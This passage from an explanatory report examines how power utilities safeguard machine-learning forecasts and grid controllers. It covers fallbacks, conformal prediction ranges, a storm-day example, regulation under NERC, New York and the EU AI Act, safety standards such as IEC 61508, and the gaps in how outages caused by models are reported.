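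An action that is safe now can also cause trouble later. A battery that holds 200 megawatt-hours and discharges at 50 megawatts from 1 p.m. never overloads the line, but it is empty by 5 p.m., just before the evening peak. Preventing this requires a limit on stored energy as well as on power. Staff should also log how often the filter steps in, because a controller that needs correcting several times a day probably isn't ready for service.

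### Fallbacks

A *fallback* is a simpler, trusted method that takes over when the learned model seems unreliable. Stewart and colleagues suggest switching to operators or to cautious fixed rules when the model's output is out of bounds or its confidence is low. Low confidence is a poor trigger by itself, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong outputs in conditions missing from its training data. An alarm from one of the other safeguards is often a better trigger.

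Switching to a backup forecasting model too often adds little error. If the main model's average error is 1.5%, the backup's is 2.5%, and false alarms cause a switch on 18 days a year, the average error for the year rises by only 0.05 percentage points. Operators can therefore use a sensitive alarm. Handing a live controller's work to a person is riskier, because the handover tends to come at the hardest moment and the person may be out of practice.

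The backup can fail for the same reason as the main model. ERCOT's backup forecasts in December 2022 were also too low, partly because they relied on a single weather provider. If both models use the same weather forecast and it is 8 °F too warm, switching to the backup does not remove that error. A utility should test the backup on past storms as well, ideally with weather data from a different provider.

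### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's past errors into a range around each new forecast. It works with any model. Engineers set aside $n$ *calibration* days that were not in the training data and sort the sizes of the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. For a range that should miss no more than a share $\alpha$ of the time, the half-width $q$ is the error in position

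$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration days and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error was 1,900 megawatts, a forecast of 50,000 gets a range from 48,100 to 51,900.

The rule works because adding the new day to the calibration days makes 100 days in total. If the new day is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This requires no assumption about the distribution of the errors, but it does require the new day to be like the calibration days, so the guarantee does not cover a day with a record storm.

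Even when that condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average. A 90% range may miss on 36 days a year, and all 36 could be the coldest days. Higher percentages soon require more data than is available. A 99.9% range needs at least 999 calibration days, because with fewer the formula requires an error larger than any on record. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids this limit by using extreme value statistics to extrapolate beyond the largest recorded error. Its ranges had much better coverage than ordinary ones at levels above 95%, though they depend on the extrapolation being right.

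Prediction ranges for energy data often cover a smaller share of actual values than intended. Nikseresht tested eight forecasting models with 90% conformal ranges based on earlier errors. The ranges covered 84% to 89% of actual demand values in New England and 74% to 90% in PJM's area, where the three test years included the pandemic. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) found coverage of 86.1% for storm outage forecasts, and the shortfall depended on the type of storm. A utility couldn't correct for storm type in advance, because the study's storm types came from reports written after the event.

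Forecast ranges for single hours can also mislead a hydropower company. A pumped-storage plant that makes up for forecast errors has to absorb their running total over the day, which grows when errors are in the same direction. Nikseresht calculated how much energy two real plants should hold in reserve. When the calculation treated hourly errors as unrelated, the total exceeded the reserve on 37% of days in New England and 58% in PJM's area, rather than the expected 5% and 8%. When it included the links between hours, the total exceeded the reserve on 4% and 9% of days.

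### Adaptive ranges

Adaptive versions adjust the range as new errors come in. *conformalForecast* (2026), a software package that its developers demonstrate on the Australian market operator's price forecasts, includes a well-known method that changes the allowed miss rate after each forecast:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the last range missed and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the allowed miss rate changes. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers that rate from 10% to 9.1%, which widens the next range slightly. A success raises it by 0.1 percentage points. These changes cancel out only if about one range in ten misses, so long-run coverage reaches 90% on any sequence of data, as *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) explains.

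The method widens the range only after a miss, so it can't help on the first day of a storm. If it adjusts slowly, it also recovers slowly, as *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) found for a related method after abrupt changes in the data. Adjusting too fast can push the allowed miss rate to zero, which makes the range infinitely wide. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compares six adaptive methods on half-hourly demand in New South Wales from the 1990s. Their ranges covered 93% to 95% of values, but the longest run of consecutive misses varied from one to seven between methods, and one method's average width was infinite.

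Agrawal and O'Sullivan tested another adaptive approach, which recalculated the correction each day from the latest 60 days. It raised the coverage of the neural network's 90% ranges from 89.5% to 90.0%, but coverage of the 52 hours above £200 rose only from 6 hours to 10. The method moves the ends of every hour's range by the same amounts, so it can't widen the range only when a spike is likely. Combining the three models covered 34 of those 52 hours, with slightly narrower ranges on average.

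Conformal methods work better when they account for differences in conditions. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives more weight to past errors from similar conditions. The resulting ranges stayed close to their 80% target at every hour of the day, while those from ordinary methods were well off target in the early morning and evening. The weighting helps only where the records include similar conditions.

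Results for weather forecasts are more encouraging. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026), the coverage of adaptive ranges stayed within about one percentage point of 90%, but so did that of fixed ranges calculated separately for each location. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) found that the adjustment improved coverage almost everywhere, and sometimes helped more in extreme weather than in typical weather because the original ranges for extremes were worse. Coverage of extremes can improve and still be unreliable, so an operator should ask for the coverage figure on record-cold days.

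### One forecast on a storm day

In the earlier example of an invented utility, the coldest training evening was 15 °F, and the decision trees forecast 47,000 megawatts for any colder evening. The utility's backup is a linear formula that uses forecasts from the same weather provider. On Wednesday morning the provider forecasts 8 °F for Thursday evening, but the temperature will fall to 0 °F and demand will reach 55,000 megawatts.

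| Time | Event | Response of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The summer before | Engineers run the model at 10, 0 and −10 °F | The forecast is 47,000 MW each time, which exposes the fault |
| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | The forecast of 8 °F arrives | The input check passes it, and the detector of unfamiliar conditions sounds |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | The trees forecast 47,000 MW and the backup 49,600 | The gap exceeds the 2,000 MW limit for disagreement, but the conformal range (45,100 to 48,900) gives no warning |
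| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | Staff choose which slow power plants to start | They can switch to the backup and add a margin |
| Thursday, 6 a.m. | The weather forecast drops to 0 °F | The backup rises to 52,000 MW while the trees stay at 47,000 |
| Thursday, 6 p.m. | Demand reaches 55,000 MW | The adaptive range records a miss and widens for Friday |
| Sunday | The storm has passed | The drift alarm has its first three days of data |

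The summer test would have taken the least work of the protections, because it needs only the model and a few made-up temperatures. The two useful alarms sound on Wednesday, while there is still time to start slow plants. By Thursday morning the fault is even more obvious, but the only remaining options are fast gas turbines, imports and customers who agree to use less power.

Switching to the backup on Wednesday reduces the error from 8,000 to 5,400 megawatts. The weather forecast accounts for 2,400 megawatts of the remaining error and the formula for 3,000. If staff also add a 3,000-megawatt margin, the shortfall is 2,400 megawatts, which reserves and fast turbines could probably cover. If a second weather provider had forecast 2 °F, the backup's figure would have risen to 51,400 megawatts, and the difference between the two providers would have given staff a reason to choose a larger margin.

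## What regulators and standards require, and how failures are reported

Few laws require a utility to test a machine learning model on past storms or to keep a fallback ready. As of December 2026, the binding rules for power grids are mostly based on what a system does, regardless of whether it uses machine learning. The European Union has the most detailed law on AI, but its main requirements for AI used in electricity supply do not apply yet. Most of the rest is voluntary guidance.

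### What NERC's standards already cover

NERC writes and enforces the mandatory reliability standards for the US transmission grid under a 2006 certification (Federal Register, 2026). None of the standards seems to be written specifically for AI, but several apply to a machine learning model if it does a job they cover.

| Standard | What it requires | Effect on a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-010 | Procedures for judging the quality of real-time data and analysis | Covers models used in real-time assessments, but sets no accuracy target |
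| PRC-027 | A review of newly developed protection settings | Settings that a model proposes need the same review |
| PRC-012 | Outside review of new or functionally changed remedial action schemes | A scheme that retrains itself may need repeated reviews |
| CIP-010 | Authorised, documented software changes on important control computers | A new version of the model may count as a software change |

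A *remedial action scheme* responds automatically to a dangerous condition, for example by disconnecting a power plant when a major line fails. The regional reliability coordinator has up to four months to review a new or changed scheme. A machine-learning scheme retrained weekly could go through about 17 versions in that time. PRC-012 does not specify whether retraining counts as a functional change.

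NERC's cybersecurity standards cover computers whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. They would usually cover a closed-loop controller but not a day-ahead forecasting program, although forecasting errors can leave a whole region short of power. No NERC standard limits the size of errors in demand forecasts.

Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, rates AI as a moderate risk to the region. The rating also covers cyberattacks and the electricity that AI consumes. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, Dziho (2026) advises companies to fit AI into the existing NERC frameworks. This is practical for a learned controller that takes over an established protection task, but the frameworks contain little that applies to a forecast. Stewart and colleagues found that existing standards are not fully equipped for risks specific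 to AI, and that there is no standardised way to test whether AI is safe to use on the grid in all conditions.

NERC's authority also does not cover local distribution networks, which the states regulate. Few states have rules for AI on those networks. A 2025 Montana law requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, but it sets no test that the AI has to pass. Federal advice, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards institute NIST, is voluntary.

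### New York's inquiry

New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit of AI use at gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). According to Utility Dive (2026), the Commission's order directs utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their AI policies and procedures. The Commission will then compare those procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks.

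New York utilities must report their AI use twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due in 60 days, which would be mid-November. National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, said it would provide the inventory of its AI use.

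The order lists hallucinations, biased algorithms, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness" among the risks to safety and reliability. Brittleness fairly describes a model that forecasts well only when the weather is within the range of its training data. The Commission acknowledged that it does not know how widely utilities use AI. Known uses include predicting outages and electricity use, studying drone images of trees near power lines, and finding spare grid capacity for large new customers.

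The Commission's very broad definition of AI includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. It is close to the definition in federal law. Read literally, it includes a one-line regression formula in a spreadsheet. One utility might list hundreds of such formulas and another none, so the number of systems listed would be a poor measure of how much each utility depends on AI.

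The inventories could still be useful after a failure. If they name suppliers and one utility discovers a fault like the double-counted holiday in Texas, the Commission could quickly find others that use the same product. But the published accounts mention no duty to report a model's errors. A utility could list its forecasting model twice a year without ever disclosing that the forecast was 8% too low on the coldest day. The inventories may also omit the most important forecast, that of statewide demand, because the grid operator that produces it is federally regulated.

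### The EU's AI Act and Britain's guidance

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. An explanatory passage in the Act, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function.

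A machine-learning alarm that detects dangerously hot transformers probably qualifies. A day-ahead demand forecast probably doesn't, because it doesn't directly protect anything. A machine-learning controller that dispatches power plants is harder to classify. Its failure could damage property, which fits the main definition, but a grid can't function without dispatch, so the explanatory passage seems to exclude it. The law may therefore cover the controller less clearly than an alarm meant to catch its mistakes.

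Developers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also identify gaps in the data and ways to address them. For example, a developer whose records contain no deep freeze would have to document that gap and plan for it.

The system has to log events automatically, and the companies that supply and use it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is long enough to start investigating most storms, but some faults develop slowly. If a turbine sensor starts to drift in January and engineers notice in October, the logs from the first three months may have been deleted. The Act also requires that people be able to override or stop the system.

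Developers of systems for electricity supply assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which could leave many installed models uncovered for years.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply. That agreement needed formal adoption, so a company should check the Act's current text before relying on the later date.

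Britain has no equivalent law. In May 2025, its energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem asks companies to match their oversight to the risk and to aim for safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but existing licence conditions still apply, so its voluntary status doesn't excuse a company whose model causes an outage.

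### How a safety standard turns a claim into evidence

Engineers have a longer tradition of proving that protective equipment is reliable enough. The basic standard is IEC 61508, which covers electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. Engineers first estimate how often a hazard would cause harm without protection ($F_0$) and how often they could tolerate it ($F_T$). The protection's probability of failing when needed, $P$, then has to satisfy

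$$F_0\,P\le F_T$$

If the pressure in a boiler would reach a dangerous level once in 10 years, and the company will tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years, the protection may fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed. This limit falls in the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels, which covers failure probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The fourth and strictest level goes down to 1 in 100,000.

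Engineers could not establish such a figure by waiting for failures. By the previous section's calculation for clean records, that would take about 1,500 occasions without a failure, or 15,000 years at one occasion every ten years. They therefore estimate the figure for hardware by combining the known failure rates of its components, and for software they rely heavily on the development process. A team writes down everything the software must do, links each requirement to a part of the design, the code and a test, and has an independent assessor check the records.

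A learned model does not fit this process, because it has no complete written specification. A conventional program might have to open a valve whenever the pressure exceeds 180 bar for two seconds. A model that detects failing bearings is instead trained on thousands of recorded examples, because nobody can describe every temperature pattern that indicates a fault. An assessor can't link a requirement to any particular weight, and has no definition of the correct output outside the range of the examples.

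Ordinary measures of test coverage are also much less useful for neural networks. Testers of conventional software check that their tests have run every line of code. A neural network runs mostly the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run nearly all of its code and leave almost all of its behaviour untested.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software above the lowest safety integrity level, but it gives no method for assessing a trained model. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, tries to provide one by sorting AI into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs additional methods, and no known methods provide enough assurance for the third. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might belong in the first class, and a network with proven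 output limits in the second.

In the 2024 document, the evidence a model needs also depends on what the model does. One that decides when to trip a turbine needs much stronger evidence than one that engineers have isolated from every safety function. But the document gives guidance and sets no requirements. A planned follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set definite requirements. Companies can already get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but that certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't show that a particular model is good.

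DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, published a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems in 2023 (DNV-RP-0671). It is voluntary and uses an *assurance case*, which divides a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support or refute each.

For the invented utility in the storm example, the broad claim might be that forecast errors will not cause disconnections more than once in ten years. A smaller claim would be that the forecast keeps rising as the temperature falls below that of the coldest training day. The summer test at 0 °F would have disproved this, and the utility would have had to fix the model or limit its use. Another smaller claim would be that the backup works in severe cold, and the only evidence might be six past cold snaps. The assurance case makes it clear how limited that evidence is, but someone still has to decide whether it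 is enough.

The figures in an assurance case also need clear definitions. As a teaching example, Dziho trained a model to identify points on a small network that are at risk of voltage problems. It was right in 38 of 45 cases (84%) but missed 5 of the 21 points at risk. One slide gives the "missed event rate" as 76.2%, which is actually the share the model found. The missed rate was 23.8%, and with only 21 points at risk, the rate in wider use could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 47%. The wrong label matters little in a classroom, but a regulator who received the same table could not tell from the label what the company was claiming.

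### Matching controls to the harm an error could do

A utility can't gather this much evidence for every model, so it has to decide which models need it most. Idaho National Laboratory's *consequence analysis*, described by Stewart and colleagues, starts from the harm a failure could do. Analysts first sort failures by whether the system is unavailable, inaccurate or late. They then rate the possible results on nine criteria, including the size and length of an outage, danger to people, damage to equipment, cost, and whether staff can still understand what the system is doing.

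The result is the ranking described earlier, from green for predictive maintenance through orange for locating faults to red for autonomous grid control. Red uses need the most thorough testing, monitoring and contingency planning, and the utility should also ask whether it needs AI there at all.

A day-ahead forecast and an automatic protection setting illustrate the method. An overcurrent relay disconnects a line when the current exceeds its setting. Suppose a line carries up to 400 amperes in normal use, and its weakest fault would draw 900. Engineers want the setting to be at least 1.25 times the normal maximum and at most the fault current divided by 1.5, so it must be between 500 and 600 amperes. Fault currents change as solar panels and batteries switch on and off, so a utility might let a learned model adjust the setting.

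| Failure | Day-ahead demand forecast | Automatic protection setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | Staff use a backup forecast | The relay keeps its last approved setting |
| Inaccurate | Too few plants are ready, but staff have hours to respond | The relay disconnects a healthy line or leaves a fault connected, with no time for anyone to step in |
| Late | Harmless until the scheduling deadline | The old setting may no longer suit the network |
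| Suitable controls | Second forecast, safety margin, staff approval | Fixed limits of 500 and 600 amperes, backup relay, engineers' approval of the limits |

A setting of 350 amperes would cut off customers on a busy evening. At 1,000 amperes, the relay would not respond to the weakest fault, and a backup relay would have to disconnect a larger area. The fixed limits prevent both errors as long as the engineers' figures are right. If a large generator shuts down and the weakest fault current falls to 600 amperes, the upper limit drops to 400, below the lower limit of 500, so no setting is acceptable and the line needs a different kind of protection. The program should then raise an alarm instead of choosing the least bad setting.

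A forecast may be wrong by thousands of megawatts and still need less strict controls than a setting for one power line, because people have time to correct the forecast. This no longer holds if the forecast feeds directly into automatic dispatch. Stewart and colleagues note that the consequences of the same use can be moderate at one company and high at another.

The colours show how severe the analysts think an event would be, but they do not account for how often it would happen. A utility would have to add its own estimates of how often bad data, software faults and unfamiliar weather occur.

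The laboratory used the same criteria to rate the consequences of not using AI. It rated them high for fault detection, where slower detection could leave a fallen line live in dry grass, moderate for autonomous control, and low for predictive maintenance. By these ratings, autonomous control carries the greatest danger from errors, but delaying it does less harm than delaying fault detection. The expected benefits also need checking. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for grid operators, cites data from several industries in which 95% of organisations reported little or no measurable return from AI.

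### What outage reports record

Regulators learn about most grid failures through reports of their effects. Under NERC's standard EOP-004, a large utility must report a loss of at least 300 megawatts of customer load that lasts 15 minutes or more. A severe forecast error doesn't meet that threshold if reserves cover it. US utilities also report major disturbances to the Department of Energy on a form that lists causes including weather, equipment failure, cyber events and operator action. The form has no separate entry for a machine learning model, so a company would probably choose "other" or name the equipment that eventually failed.

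Protection errors are better documented. Utilities have to investigate when a relay on the transmission grid trips wrongly or fails to trip, and NERC collects the causes. One category is incorrect settings, but it doesn't separate settings that a model chose from those that an engineer miscalculated, so no one could tell from the statistics whether learned settings were more dangerous.

A thorough investigation can find that software and data contributed to a blackout. After the blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, a joint task force identified problems with two programs, neither of which was a machine learning model. The alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed without its operators noticing. The regional coordinator's state estimator was out of action for much of the afternoon, first because data about a line was missing and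 then because an analyst had forgotten to turn its automatic runs back on.

No official report on a major blackout appears to name a machine learning model as a cause. The European grid operators' expert panel traced the collapse in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 to a cascade of excessive voltages. In their inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott, FERC and NERC did not publish what kinds of model had produced the demand forecasts that were too low.

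Public databases of AI incidents have the same gap. The best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, depend heavily on news reports. Journalists can readily cover a car crash or a chatbot's false statement because outsiders can see it, but they rarely learn that a reservoir forecast was far too low or that an operator rejected a dangerous recommendation. Neither database seems to contain a well-documented case in which a machine learning model accidentally caused a blackout.

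The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems in Europe to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. A blackout that ends the same evening may not count as irreversible, but deaths or serious property damage would still require a report. Developers would not have to report near misses.

### How much the absence of cases is worth

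The lack of recorded blackouts is some evidence that learned models have not often caused them. How strong that evidence is depends on how long utilities have used the models and how likely an investigation would be to identify one as the cause. If the chance of identification is $q$ and the record covers $n$ years of use, added up over all operators, the upper limit on the yearly rate from the previous section becomes

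$$p\approx\frac{3}{nq}$$

A clean record is much more reassuring for learned forecasts than for learned controllers, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 grid operators have each used learned forecasts for ten years, or 500 years of combined use, with no blackout attributed to a model. If investigators would always recognise a model's part in a blackout, the upper limit on the rate of such blackouts is 0.6% a year for each operator. If they would recognise it in only one case in five, the limit rises to 3%, or about one blackout per operator every 33 years. For learned closed-loop control, with perhaps 20 years of combined use, the limit would be 15% a year even with perfect investigations.

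The calculation also assumes each blackout has one cause, but most have several. A short summary of Elliott, for example, would list the power plant failures before the low forecasts. A model could likewise contribute to many outages without being the main cause of any.

Forecast errors are easier for outsiders to study than other model failures. Dziho points out that ERCOT, for example, publishes its demand forecasts beside actual demand. Anyone can therefore find the days with the largest errors, but they usually can't find out which model made the forecast, what data it used or whether staff changed the result. For turbine alarms, reservoir forecasts and automatic switching, even the errors are mostly private.

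Since 1976, pilots and air-traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. Grid companies share some lessons through NERC, but there seems to be no comparable public scheme for machine-learning errors that operators corrected or reserves covered before they caused harm.
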